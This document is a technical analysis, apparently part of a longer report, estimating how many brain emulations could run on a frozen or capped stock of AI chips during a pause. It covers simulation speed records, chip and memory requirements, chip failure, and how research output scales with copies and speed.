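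A program that sends spikes only where they are needed could run faster than these figures, since it would not need to collect every spike on every chip. But the formula assumes that all chips finish at the same moment. Zenke and Gerstner found that plasticity makes this less likely, because the work of updating synapses depends on how many spikes each processor receives. In a network of 25,000 neurons on one machine, processors with plasticity on waited about 0.05 milliseconds for the slowest at each exchange. The exchanges came every 0.8 milliseconds of brain time, so this wait alone would cap the speed at 16 times real time. Their processors are old, and newer ones might wait less, but an emulation would have to wait for the slowest of far more processors.

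CerebroSim shows the same levelling-off at a much larger scale. When Feng and colleagues ran half a brain on more and more nodes, the program scaled at 93% efficiency up to 9,216 nodes but at only 71% on 18,432. That last doubling made the program only about 1.5 times as fast, because the nodes no longer had enough computing to do while they waited for messages.

### The speed records

The fastest simulations are of a very small piece of brain. Since 2018, groups have competed to speed up a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. When the model first appeared in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the groups' results up to 2023.

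| Year | Hardware | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 GPU | 0.5 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 |
| 2022 | Two ordinary servers | 1.9 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 FPGAs | 4 |
| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 20 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 |
| 2026 | Eight Graphcore chips | At most 15.6 |

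Kauth and colleagues set the 2023 speed record with a cluster of FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture to suit one task. Their boards have dedicated circuits for routing spikes. Senk and colleagues point out that ordinary processors take longer just to communicate between machines than this cluster takes to run the whole simulation.

Kauth and colleagues also ran a network of only 77 neurons on their 35 boards. This network had a thousandth as many neurons as the full one, but the speed rose only from 20 to 34 times real time. Synchronising the boards evidently took up most of each step, and it takes about as long for a tiny network as for a full one. A single board, which has no others to synchronise with, ran the 77 neurons at 124 times real time.

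*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the current record of 22.7 times real time, or 4.4 microseconds per step, on four Graphcore chips, the fewest that can hold the model. Each chip has 1,472 small cores with their own fast memory beside them, so a core can look up a synapse almost immediately. Doubling the number of chips makes the simulation slower, because the neurons in this benchmark are so simple that there is hardly any computing left to divide, and the spikes have further to travel.

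All these runs use simple leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that never change. More complicated neurons might slow a run less than expected. *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, which describes the IBM run, reports that more complex single-point neurons slowed it by only a few percent. But that program, like CerebroSim, could regenerate its random connections whenever it needed them, which an emulation can't do.

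The GPU result is the most relevant to a capped stock, which would consist mostly of GPUs and similar chips. At 3.7 times real time, the RTX 4090 handled about 3.5 billion arriving spikes a second. With 100,000 chips and one spike a second per neuron, each H100 would need to handle 1.7 billion arriving spikes a second to run in real time and 8.5 billion to run at five times that speed. This suggests that the central case could run in real time, though the RTX 4090 had no delays from communicating with other chips and much less to compute for each neuron.

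Larger models are much slower. Golosio and colleagues ran a model of the visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 V100 GPUs. Each second of brain activity took about 15 seconds to simulate. The team identifies communication between machines as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. The human-scale Digital Brain took at least 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

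### The fastest design at human scale

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, roughly 570,000 times as many as the benchmark. Repeating the four-chip design to hold them all would take about 2.3 million Graphcore chips. Each chip holds only about 0.9 gigabytes, and the design stores each synapse in 7 bytes. If each synapse took the 26 bytes that plasticity probably requires, the synapses alone would fill nearly five million chips.

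Such a machine would not match the record speed, because its millions of chips would fill a large data centre rather than the single box that holds four. A signal takes about a microsecond to cross 200 metres of optical fibre, which is nearly a quarter of the record's 4.4 microseconds per step, and switches would add more time. The benchmark has delays as short as one step, so its chips must exchange spikes every step. Going from four chips to eight already cut the speed by almost a third.

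The detailed neurons themselves would be less of a problem. At the record's density, each core has about 14 neurons. If each core performed two operations per clock cycle, the five-compartment neurons would add about 1.3 microseconds to each step, cutting the speed from 22.7 to roughly 17 times real time. Schöfmann and colleagues think that larger systems could be worthwhile for models with more computing to share out or with activity that stays mostly local. Both are true of an emulation to some extent. A purpose-built machine of this kind might therefore reach ten or twenty times real time if most short connections stayed within a box, but nobody has tested one anywhere near the size an emulation would need.

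### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic hardware copies some of the brain's organisation, usually by putting memory and computing together and sending messages only when a neuron fires. Some of these machines are much faster than anything in the table, but they get that speed by restricting the size or type of model.

BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, uses analogue circuits as its neurons. Their voltages follow nearly the same equations as a real neuron's, about a thousand times faster, so the chip doesn't have to calculate them step by step. One chip has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each, or 131,072 synapses in total. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that even the small cortical benchmark would need over 2,000 chips. A human brain would need about 1.3 billion, with about eight circuits working together to give each neuron its 2,000 synapses. A newer manufacturing process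 could fit more on a chip, but an analogue circuit can run only the kinds of neuron and synapse that its designers built into it. If researchers found an error in the learning rule, they might have to replace the hardware.

Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, is digital and much larger. It contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and can hold up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel says it can run 20 times faster than a human brain at full capacity, and up to 200 times faster with fewer neurons. But at full capacity each neuron has only about 110 synapses. Holding all of a human brain's synapses would take about 1,300 Hala Points, or 1.5 million chips, not counting anything extra for plasticity. The speed would again depend on the links between chips. Schöfmann and colleagues note that the earlier Loihi chip also restricted synaptic precision, delays and the behaviour of neurons.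 Intel didn't intend Hala Point for modelling real brains.

### The speeds that strategists assume

Writers on the consequences of emulation usually assume much higher speeds. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), a detailed forecast of an economy run by emulations, a typical emulation thinks about a thousand times faster than a person. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses speed-ups of ten thousand and a million times. At a million times human speed, an emulation could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day.

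Hanson argues that because a brain does so much in parallel, the cost of running an emulation should rise roughly in proportion to its speed over a very wide range. His scenario may be as much as a century away, when computers are cheap enough for emulations to undercut human wages. Proportional cost is a reasonable assumption for an economy that can design new hardware for the purpose and build whole cities of it, but for H100s on an ordinary network it fails at much lower speeds.

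Bostrom compares the components of brains and computers rather than describing a particular machine. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a processor's clock ticks about two billion times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels over a million times faster. But signals in a data centre have further to go, because it is about a thousand times wider than a brain. A spike needs at least a millisecond or so to cross the brain, and a signal needs about a microsecond to cross 200 metres of optical fibre. So a machine of that size can cut the brain's long-distance delays by a factor of about a thousand, or a few thousand for slower nerve fibres. A million-fold reduction would need a computer not much bigger than a brain.

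For a capped stock, the chips' arithmetic capacity limits speed even more tightly. If one emulation needs 6 × 10^17 FLOP/s to run in real time, running it at a thousand times real time would take 4.6 million H100s at perfect utilisation, more than a tenth of the world's stock of about 40 million. At 5% utilisation it would take over 90 million. Bostrom's speed of ten thousand times real time would take 46 million even at perfect utilisation, and a million times real time would take 4.6 billion.

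Neither book is about a pause, and the speeds in both depend on hardware that a pause might forbid. Anyone who uses those speeds in a pause proposal has to explain where the hardware would come from. A freeze on chip production would stop a project from building the specialized machines that come closest to these speeds. It would also remove the main source of past improvement. Schöfmann and colleagues find that, apart from the FPGA machines, gains on the cortical benchmark have largely followed improvements in chip manufacturing. Software can still help a lot when the first version uses the hardware badly. SpiNNaker went from a twentieth of real time to real time in a year, with the same type of chip, by distributing the work differently.

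A treaty could exempt one supervised factory that made chips only for emulations. Chips like Graphcore's would be awkward to exempt because they are designed for machine learning and could train AI models just as well. Analogue chips like those in BrainScaleS would be safer because they are so specialised. But a brain would take over a billion of the current BrainScaleS chips, whereas Nvidia had shipped only about seven million chips of its two latest generations by October 2025. The project would first need a far denser design, and would have to settle on a model of neurons and synapses before ordering the chips.

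### Speeds for the later estimates

The estimates below assume that emulations run on existing AI chips at between a tenth of real time and five times real time, with real time as the central figure.

| Case | Speed-up | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1 | About 55,000 H100s, enough to hold the brain in memory, with software no more efficient than CerebroSim |
| Central | 1 | 100,000 H100s at about 5% utilisation |
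| Fast | 5 | 500,000 H100s at about 5% utilisation, or 100,000 at about 25% |

The fast case depends on chips exchanging spikes only about once every ten steps. With 100,000 chips, it also comes close to the limit of their memory bandwidth, and no large brain simulation has reached 25% utilisation. Running at ten or twenty times real time may be possible on purpose-built hardware, but the estimates exclude it because a frozen stock wouldn't contain the millions of suitable chips it needs.

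## Emulation-years under each cap

The table divides each of the four reference stocks of chips by the number of chips one emulation occupies, which gives the emulation-years that stock can produce in a calendar year. The first five rows count only arithmetic and assume that every H100 does 67 trillion ordinary operations a second and never waits for data. The last three rows use the full chip counts, which also allow for memory and idle time. None of the rows account for repairs or other overheads yet.

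| What the program represents | H100s per emulation | Reserved site (100,000) | 1% of world stock (400,000) | 10% of world stock (4 million) | Whole world stock (40 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model, 10^15 FLOP/s | 15 | 6,700 | 27,000 | 270,000 | 2.7 million |
| Spiking network, 10^18 | 15,000 | 6.7 | 27 | 270 | 2,700 |
| Five-compartment neurons, clock-driven, 1.4 × 10^19 | 209,000 | 0.48 | 1.9 | 19 | 190 |
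| Electrophysiology, 10^22 | 149 million | 0.0007 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Metabolome, 10^25 | 149 billion | 0.0000007 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 |
| Five-compartment, event-driven, with plasticity: low count | 10,000 | 10 | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| The same, central count | 100,000 | 1 | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| The same, high count | 400,000 | 0.25 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

The central row is the best single guess. It estimates that one reserved site would run one emulated researcher at biological speed, and that a tenth of the world's AI hardware would run forty.

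The arithmetic-only rows are best cases, and some are much too high. A spiking network would need only 15,000 chips for its arithmetic, but those chips hold 1.2 petabytes, and storing a human brain's synapses and their plasticity takes about 4.4 petabytes. Holding that much data requires 55,000 chips, which cuts that row to 1.8, 7, 73 and 730. The population model has no individual synapses, so it probably couldn't hold a particular person's memories, and its millions of emulation-years don't count as researcher-years.

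The electrophysiology row uses the figure published in the 2008 roadmap. Using the corrected figure of about 10^21 would multiply every cell in the row by ten, but the whole world stock would still run fewer than three people.

All the rows treat an H100-equivalent as an actual H100. But H100-equivalents are measured in 8-bit operations, so a newer chip may do much less ordinary arithmetic than its rating suggests, and the real totals could be lower.

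### One row, step by step

The central row comes from the following steps.

1. Each of 170 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, and each spike takes 100 operations. That makes 1.7 × 10^16 operations a second.
2. Scattered memory access and traffic between chips each multiply this by three, and plasticity doubles it, for a total of 3.1 × 10^17.
3. The 86 billion neurons take 3.45 × 10^6 operations a second each, or 3.0 × 10^17 together. The whole brain therefore takes 6.1 × 10^17 FLOP/s.
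4. An H100 does 130 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 4,700 chips would be enough if they were never idle.
5. At 5% utilisation the count rises to 94,000, which rounds to 100,000.
6. Memory needs only 55,000 chips, so arithmetic sets the count.
7. The four stocks divided by 100,000 give 1, 4, 40 and 400.

Step 5 has the largest effect and the least evidence behind it. No simulation near this size has reached 5%.

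### Checking the numbers against other totals

Epoch AI counted just over 15 million H100-equivalents when it launched its chip database. At 67 trillion operations a second each, these chips perform about 10^21 FLOP/s. If arithmetic speed were the only limit, they could run a million population models, 1,000 spiking networks, 72 clock-driven five-compartment brains, a tenth of one brain at the electrophysiology level or a ten-thousandth of one at the metabolome level. At the LessWrong memo's figure of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation, they could run 375 to 1,500 emulations. The current stock, used in the last column of the table, is 2.7 times as large, which raises that range to between 1,000 and 4,000 emulations.

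The memo also gives global totals for three years, using its central figure of 20,000 chips per emulation.

| End of year | Memo, all hardware | Memo, 1% | At 100,000 chips each, all hardware | At 100,000 chips each, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 900 | 9 | 160 | 1.6 |
| 2026 | 2,000 | 20 | 400 | 4 |
| 2027 | 5,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 10 |

The two sets of totals differ by a factor of five or a little more. Almost none of the gap comes from the size of the stock, because the memo takes its stocks from Dean, whose forecasts are close to the figures used here.

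The totals differ because the estimates assume different numbers of chips per emulation. Keeping every synapse raises the memo's figure from 20,000 chips to 55,000, because the full brain needs that many to fit in memory. Allowing for idle arithmetic units raises it again to about 100,000. The memo's totals are the better estimate if half the synapses are dispensable and programmers can keep the chips reasonably busy, but nobody has demonstrated either.

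### Four ways to get the total wrong

Published and informal estimates of this kind can differ by a factor of ten or more, often because of one of four recognisable mistakes.

| Mistake | Effect on the world total | How to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Using the speed of the matrix units, 10^15 operations a second | 2,900 clock-driven emulations instead of 190 | One brain at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s occupies about 14,000 chips |
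| Assuming that chips always run at peak speed | 8,500 event-driven emulations instead of 400 | One brain occupies fewer than 5,000 chips |
| Ignoring memory | 2,700 spiking networks instead of 730 at most | The brain's data, divided among its chips, exceeds what each chip can hold |
| Counting speed twice | 2,000 emulation-years instead of 400, at five times real time | The total rises with the assumed speed although the hardware stays the same |

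A quick memory test catches several of these mistakes. Spreading 4.4 petabytes across 4,700 chips would require 936 gigabytes per chip, but an H100 holds 80. Each of the memo's 20,000 chips would have to hold 220 gigabytes with all the synapses, or 100 with half of them pruned, so the memo's central figure narrowly fails the test even on the memo's own assumptions.

Speed cancels out of the formula for emulation-years unless the chips have idle arithmetic capacity. The easiest mistake is to count speed twice, for example by calculating that the hardware can run 400 emulations at real time, then multiplying by five because emulations can run at five times that speed. An estimate that relies on idle capacity should show where that capacity is.

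### Totals below one

A total below one means that the stock can run a single mind only slower than real time. In the high case, the reserved site produces 0.25 emulation-years a year, so one emulated researcher would experience three months for every calendar year. To the researcher, an hour's conversation with a living colleague would feel like fifteen minutes, with the colleague speaking at four times the normal rate, so they would communicate better in writing.

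Much smaller values are useless in practice. At the electrophysiology level, all the AI chips on Earth yield 0.27 emulation-years per calendar year, so a year of thought takes nearly four calendar years. At the metabolome level, one experienced day takes about ten years on the same chips.

Even these slow runs are possible only if the brain model fits in memory. The metabolome model tracks 10^18 concentrations, which take up 4 billion gigabytes at four bytes each. The world stock holds between 3.2 and 5.6 billion gigabytes, depending on the mix of chips. A reserved site would hold about a four-hundredth of the world stock's memory, so it couldn't run the emulation at any speed, and the value in its cell doesn't describe a possible run.

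### A pause with no new chips

Multiplying a yearly total by the length of the pause works only if the stock stays the same size. Under a production halt it shrinks. If chips fail at a constant rate *d* a year, a stock that starts at *S* has S × e^(−dt) chips left after *t* years. Adding this up over a pause of *T* years gives

stock-years = S × (1 − e^(−dT)) ÷ d

where a stock-year is the use of one chip for a year. For ten years at a rate of 10%, dT is 1, e^(−1) is 0.368, and the result is 0.632 ÷ 0.1, or 6.3 times the initial stock. (The figure of 6.2 given earlier for the same pause assumes that exactly 10% of the chips are gone by the end of each year, which is a continuous rate of 10.5%.) On the central count, a tenth of the world stock would supply about 250 emulation-years over the decade and not the 400 that simple multiplication suggests.

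Each extra year of a pause adds fewer emulation-years than the year before. Twenty years at the same rate yield 8.6 emulation-years for each emulation the initial stock could run, and a pause of any length yields fewer than ten. So a government that wants more emulation-years would soon gain more from replacing broken chips than from extending the pause.

The early years of a pause contribute the most emulation-years. If emulations become ready after *R* years, the formula becomes S × (e^(−dR) − e^(−dT)) ÷ d. With *R* at five and a ten-year pause, the total is 2.4 times the initial stock, so missing the first half of the pause loses 62% of the emulation-years. Owners could switch some chips off and store them until the scan is ready, which would probably slow the losses, but nobody could use those chips in the meantime.

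A small project can also end up with too few chips to run even one emulation. The reserved site starts with 100,000 chips and after six years has only 55,000, the fewest that can hold a whole brain. Its single emulation slows down as chips fail, and then has to stop. The formula gives 6.3 emulation-years over the decade, but the site produces 4.5.

### Downtime and the body

All the chips that run one brain have to work at the same time, so if any one fails, the emulation is interrupted. At the 10% rate, 100,000 chips have 10,000 permanent failures a year, or one every 53 minutes. After each failure, the program would have to move the lost part of the brain onto a spare chip and restart everything from the last saved copy. If the emulation loses ten minutes to each failure, including the experience since that copy, its uptime is about 80%.

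An emulation on 400,000 chips would fail every 13 minutes, and the same ten-minute delay would leave it running less than a quarter of the time. Engineers would have to make restarts much faster, or store each part of the brain on two chips, before such a machine would be useful. Both calculations use an illustrative failure rate and ignore temporary faults, which clear after a restart but also interrupt the run.

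The emulation also needs a body of some kind. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people and animals deprived of sensation or movement develop deficits, which suggests that a brain has to keep interacting with something to stay healthy. They describe a dispute over how closely the emulation's body must match the original. Some argue that it would have to be a close copy, because temperament and drives depend on the original body's hormones and chemistry, and learned movements fit its exact limbs. Others argue that an adequate generic body would do, because people remain themselves after losing limbs or organs, or after a device replaces their inner ears.

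For an emulated researcher at a desk, the second view seems close to right, and neither would change the totals much. Simulating a body and a room with 1,000 H100s, a generous allowance for the kind of physics engine roboticists use, would add 1% to the central chip count. Hormone levels change slowly, and there are far fewer of them than synapses. Connecting the simulated senses to the right nerves is harder, but it takes engineering effort more than chips.

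Backups also need few chips. Zanichelli and colleagues allow two to three times the storage of a brain map for backup infrastructure, and they note that petabyte storage is common even in small and mid-sized data centres. Three copies of a 4.4-petabyte running brain would take about 13 petabytes, which ordinary disks can hold.

### Fitting and testing the model

Before an emulated researcher can start work, modellers have to fit the program to the scanned brain and then test whether it behaves like that brain. Both steps use the capped hardware, but the amount needed for fitting varies too much to predict.

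Two invented cases illustrate the scale. Fitting the fast behaviour of neurons looks feasible, since a thousand trial runs of ten simulated minutes each add up to a week of experience, or 0.02 emulation-years. Fitting the rules of learning could take vastly more, because an error in a rule may become apparent only after simulated weeks. A thousand runs of a month each come to 83 emulation-years, which on the central count would use all the capacity of a 1% stock for 21 years, or of a 10% stock for two. A project would presumably do most of this work on small animals or pieces of tissue, but it would then have to assume that the rules carry over to a whole human brain.

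The memo also describes learning the rules by simulating parts of synapses molecule by molecule. It estimates that each simulated experiment would take 10,000 to a million H100-hours, and that a million experiments might be enough if the rules are simple, for a total of 10^10 to 10^12 H100-hours. Four million H100s, a tenth of the world's AI hardware, supply 3.5 × 10^10 hours a year, so they would need between three and a half months and 28 years for this step. The upper end would take up the whole pause, though better algorithms might greatly reduce the computing needed.

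The amount of computing needed for testing is more predictable, because testing consists of running the emulation. If a project tests ten versions of the program for six months of experienced time each, it uses five emulation-years. At real-time speed, the tests take at least half a calendar year, however many chips are available.

For a ten-year pause, the next table starts from the central count and applies these deductions in order. It omits fitting because any figure for it would be arbitrary.

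| Emulation-years over ten years | Reserved site | 1% | 10% | Whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock stays constant | 10 | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |
| 10% of chips fail each year | 4.5 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Emulations also not ready until year five | 0.6 | 9.5 | 95 | 950 |
| Uptime also 80% | 0.5 | 7.6 | 76 | 760 |
| Five emulation-years also go to testing | none | 2.6 | 71 | 760 |

Testing takes the same number of emulation-years whatever the size of the project, so it uses less than a tenth of the years remaining from the larger stocks and two-thirds of those from the 1% stock. On the reserved site, the pause would end before a project finished testing whether its emulated researcher was sane. Even a stock equal to all the computing hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2024 would provide less than three years of one person's work.

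### Which inputs matter most

The ranking below varies one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. The last column shows the highest total divided by the lowest. For the level of detail, this ratio compares only arithmetic, because nobody has worked out full chip counts for the finer levels.

| Input | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Five-compartment neurons to metabolome | 700,000 |
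| Share of the stock | 0.25% to 10% | 40 |
| Utilisation | 1% to 25% | 8.5 |
| When emulations are ready, in a ten-year pause | At the start to year eight | 8 |
| Date of the freeze | End of 2025 to end of 2027 | 6 |
| Average firing rate | 1 to 5 spikes a second | 3 |
| Chip failures over ten years | None to 20% a year | 2.3 |
| Count of existing chips | 27 million to 60 million | 2.2 |
| Synapses kept | All to a fifth | 1.7 |
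| Uptime | 80% to 95% | 1.2 |

The level of detail affects the number of researchers more than all the other factors combined. If emulating a working mind requires updating the chemistry at every step, no choice of cap, share or software allows a useful number of researchers. The share has the next largest effect, and it is the only major factor that a government can set directly.

Pruning removes four-fifths of the synapses but ranks surprisingly low. At 5% utilisation, arithmetic capacity determines the chip count, and simulating the neurons still takes arithmetic, so pruning only reduces the count from 94,000 to 56,000. Raising utilisation to 25% without pruning reduces it to about 55,000, at which point memory becomes the limit. Together, the two changes bring the count down to about 11,000, an eightfold reduction, although each achieves less than a twofold reduction alone. A project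 would need both to get near the memo's optimistic figure.

Better chip statistics would hardly improve the estimate. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia's sales in the last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100-equivalents, or 65.5% of the total for the chipmakers it covers, which implies a total of about 4.5 million. If sales had stayed at that level throughout 2026, about 34 million chips would be running now. If sales had instead grown about sixfold a year, the rate Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) give for 2023 in *The Epoch Brief*, the number would be about 55 million. Even these rather extreme assumptions about the past year change the total by less than half.

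### Sandberg's Monte Carlo model

A Monte Carlo model can show how likely different combinations of inputs are, which varying one input at a time can't. It draws every uncertain input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. Sandberg (2014) used one in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* to estimate when emulation might arrive.

The model draws a level of detail from a distribution centred around detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of one level. It also draws a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars, a future path for computer prices, and dates for success in scanning and in neuroscience. Emulation arrives once hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Among those of the 100,000 scenarios where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Hardware was the last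 obstacle in 56% of scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg advises taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses. In a test in the paper's appendix, using a different set of historical computer prices moved the median date by only five years, but raised the share of scenarios in which hardware never became good enough from 20% to 51%.

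The model's closest equivalent to a count of emulated researchers is overshoot, Sandberg's term for the number of emulations that a million dollars can run when the technology arrives. The densest half of the scenarios have an overshoot below 1,000, but the top quarter reach several billion. These high values occur when the brain is simple and neuroscience takes a long time, because computers keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

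A production halt reverses this. Existing chips wear out, so each year spent waiting for the neuroscience leaves less hardware. Forecasts in which emulations appear suddenly and in huge numbers therefore don't apply under a halt, even if they are right about the neuroscience. Sandberg's model also leaves out memory, on the assumption that storage would be sufficient many years before processing power. For event-driven emulations on today's chips, memory is sometimes the tighter limit.

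The method still suits this problem. If the five-compartment model is detailed enough, one emulation could plausibly need anywhere from 10,000 to 400,000 chips, and a tenth of the world stock would yield between 10 and 400 emulation-years a year. Combining that range with the range for the number of existing chips, with both treated as independent 90% intervals on a logarithmic scale, widens the result only slightly, to between 9.6 and 420. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from how many chips one emulation needs.

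If the required level of detail follows Sandberg's distribution, centred exactly on level 5, and each draw is rounded to the nearest level, about 31% of draws fall at level 4 or below. The other 69% need at least 10^21 FLOP/s, which means a tenth of the world stock can't run even one person in real time. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the five-compartment model captures some of what level 5 adds with far less arithmetic.

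But any similar assumption gives a lopsided result. With a 31% chance of 40 emulation-years a year and a 69% chance of almost none, the average is about 12, which happens in neither case. Instead of planning for 12, a government would do better to find out which case it is in before it reserves the chips. It could do so through experiments on flies and fish, which need very little of the capped hardware.

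## How much research an emulation-year yields

Forty emulated researchers would do less than forty times as much research as one. Some would try the same idea at the same time, and some would spend weeks waiting for an experiment to finish or a living person to reply. A total in emulation-years counts this duplicated and idle time the same as productive time.

### Copies against speed

The duplication penalty is the loss when researchers work in parallel, so that doubling their number less than doubles progress. A simple model of it is

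output = s × N^k

where N is the number of copies, s is their speed-up, and k is a number between 0 and 1. One researcher at real time produces 1. If k is 1, there is no penalty, and if k is 0, extra copies add nothing. At k = 0.5, doubling the team raises its output by 41%.

The model applies no penalty to speed, because a faster researcher can still build each result on the one before.

Suppose a project has enough hardware for B emulations at real time. If speed costs hardware in proportion, the project can run N = B/s copies at speed s, and the output becomes

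s × (B/s)^k = B^k × s^(1−k)

Since k is below 1, output rises with speed. With B = 100 and k = 0.5, a hundred copies at real time produce 10, while twenty copies at five times real time produce about 22.

Running copies faster can yield more research than running more of them, even when the hardware required grows faster than the speed. If research output scales as the number of copies to the power k, and a speed-up of s takes s^c times the hardware, the speed-up yields more as long as c is below 1/k. At k = 0.5, 25 copies at real time produce five times as much as one copy, so running one copy five times faster is the better use of hardware if it takes less than 25 times as much.

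The earlier speed estimates for one emulation on many chips give a more realistic comparison. If chips exchange spikes at every time step, 500,000 H100s can run one copy at 2.7 times real time or five copies at 0.9 times real time. The single copy does 2.7 times as much research as one copy at real time would, and the five together do 2.0 times as much. With two million H100s, one copy at 3.9 times real time does only as much research as twenty slower copies. If the chips exchange spikes every ten steps, the single copy reaches 15 times real time and does three times as much research as the twenty.

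### Estimates of the penalty

Economists have tried to measure k for industries and whole countries. Many start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where A is the level of a technology, I is the research effort going into it, and θ is a constant. β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ plays the role of k.

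λ is hard to estimate because, when effort and technology both grow at steady rates, we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from their history. A field with λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2 would look the same as one with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4. But forty copies would produce 4.4 times as much as one copy if λ is 0.4, and 19 times as much if it is 0.8.

It is also unclear what to count as effort. Progress in chess programs might depend on the few people who write the best ones, or on everyone who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort explains progress significantly better than assuming λ = 0, which would mean that effort makes no difference. This is presumably due more to poor data than to research having no effect.

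They also cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Its average estimate of λ is about 0.2, though the estimates tend to be higher when effort is measured as labour, which is closer to counting copies. Some growth models set λ to 1.

Forecasts of automated AI research use values in between. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, uses a median of 0.6, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75. Both figures rest more on judgement than on measurement.

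| k | Gain from doubling the team | Output of 4 copies | Output of 40 copies | Output of 400 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 2.0 | 6.3 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 52% | 2.3 | 9.1 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 68% | 2.8 | 16 | 89 |
| 1 | 100% | 4 | 40 | 400 |

None of these values comes from alignment or philosophy, and neither field has a measure of output that could go into the equation. The economic estimates also come from research workforces that grew over decades, so they may be weak evidence about a team that grows from one person to forty overnight.

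Within alignment, k probably varies a lot from task to task. Searching an AI system for a thousand different weaknesses is easy to divide among researchers, so k could be close to 1. Working out what it would mean for a system to be aligned is harder to divide, because most of the later work depends on somebody first finding the right way to state the problem. The case for emulations relies heavily on difficult conceptual work like this, so a k of 0.5 seems reasonable and perhaps generous.

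### Evidence from copies of one AI model

The economic evidence is about people with different training and ideas. AI agents may be a better guide to copies of a single researcher, because agents that run on the same model are also copies.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared notes while they rewrote a piece of software in assembly language. Two of them started from the same version, independently chose the same improvement, and submitted nearly identical code that earned the same score, two minutes apart. Both noticed the overlap afterwards, but this didn't prevent further duplication.

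*AgentRxiv* (2025) compares three automated laboratories working in parallel with a single one. The three reached performance milestones sooner, but they cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and used their computing less efficiently.

Better organisation helps. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), teams of AI agents tried to make programs for graphics chips run faster. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs that took 1.9% to 27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that shared experience without having roles. Since 33.9% is more than 27.5%, sharing without roles must have done worse than not sharing in at least one case. This may be because agents that read the same notes settle on the same approach too early.

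Copies of one researcher could easily have the same problem. A project would probably have to make them different on purpose, by giving them separate questions, different reading and time apart.

### Work that has to wait

Speed does nothing for the parts of a project that depend on the outside world. Suppose that waiting takes up a fraction w of a project at ordinary speed and that the rest is thinking. A project that would take one year then takes w years of waiting and (1 − w)/s years of thinking, so the gain from speed is

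gain = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w)/s)

With w = 0.2, the gain is 2.8 at s = 5 and would be only 5 even if the researcher were infinitely fast. The values of w in the table are guesses, and five times real time is about the fastest an emulation could plausibly run on existing chips.

| Kind of work | Fraction spent waiting | Gain at 5 times real time | Gain at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 5% | 4.2 | 20 |
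| Mixed research | 20% | 2.8 | 5 |
| Experiments on AI models | 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
| Policy | 80% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Waiting also weakens the case for running fewer, faster emulations. With hardware for a hundred emulations at real time and k = 0.5, twenty copies at five times real time produce more research than a hundred at real time only if less than 31% of the work is waiting. If half the work is waiting, the twenty fast copies produce 7.5 units of research and the hundred slower ones produce 10.

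But while an emulation waits, the project could save it to storage and load another onto its chips, which takes under a minute if each chip can load a gigabyte a second. When half the work is waiting, an emulation running at five times real time needs its chips for only a sixth of the time, so hardware for 20 fast copies could serve 120 in rotation. Their output would be 18. At real time, 200 copies could take turns on the same hardware, and their output would be 14. The faster copies again produce more, though their advantage is much smaller than in theoretical work.

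The waiting fraction can change with the method. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the participants name "physically building stuff", running experiments and working out what a model is missing as the main limits on how far AI could accelerate brain scanning. One of them points out that it matters how often a project runs into such a limit. A team that gets stuck a few times a week might get stuck and unstuck a few times a day if the work in between went faster.

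Theoretical research would involve the least waiting, because emulations could discuss ideas with each other at their own speed. They would still need computers, which would seem slower to them. An hour-long proof check would feel like five hours to an emulation running at five times real time. Salamon counts this apparent slowness as an advantage, because emulations could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

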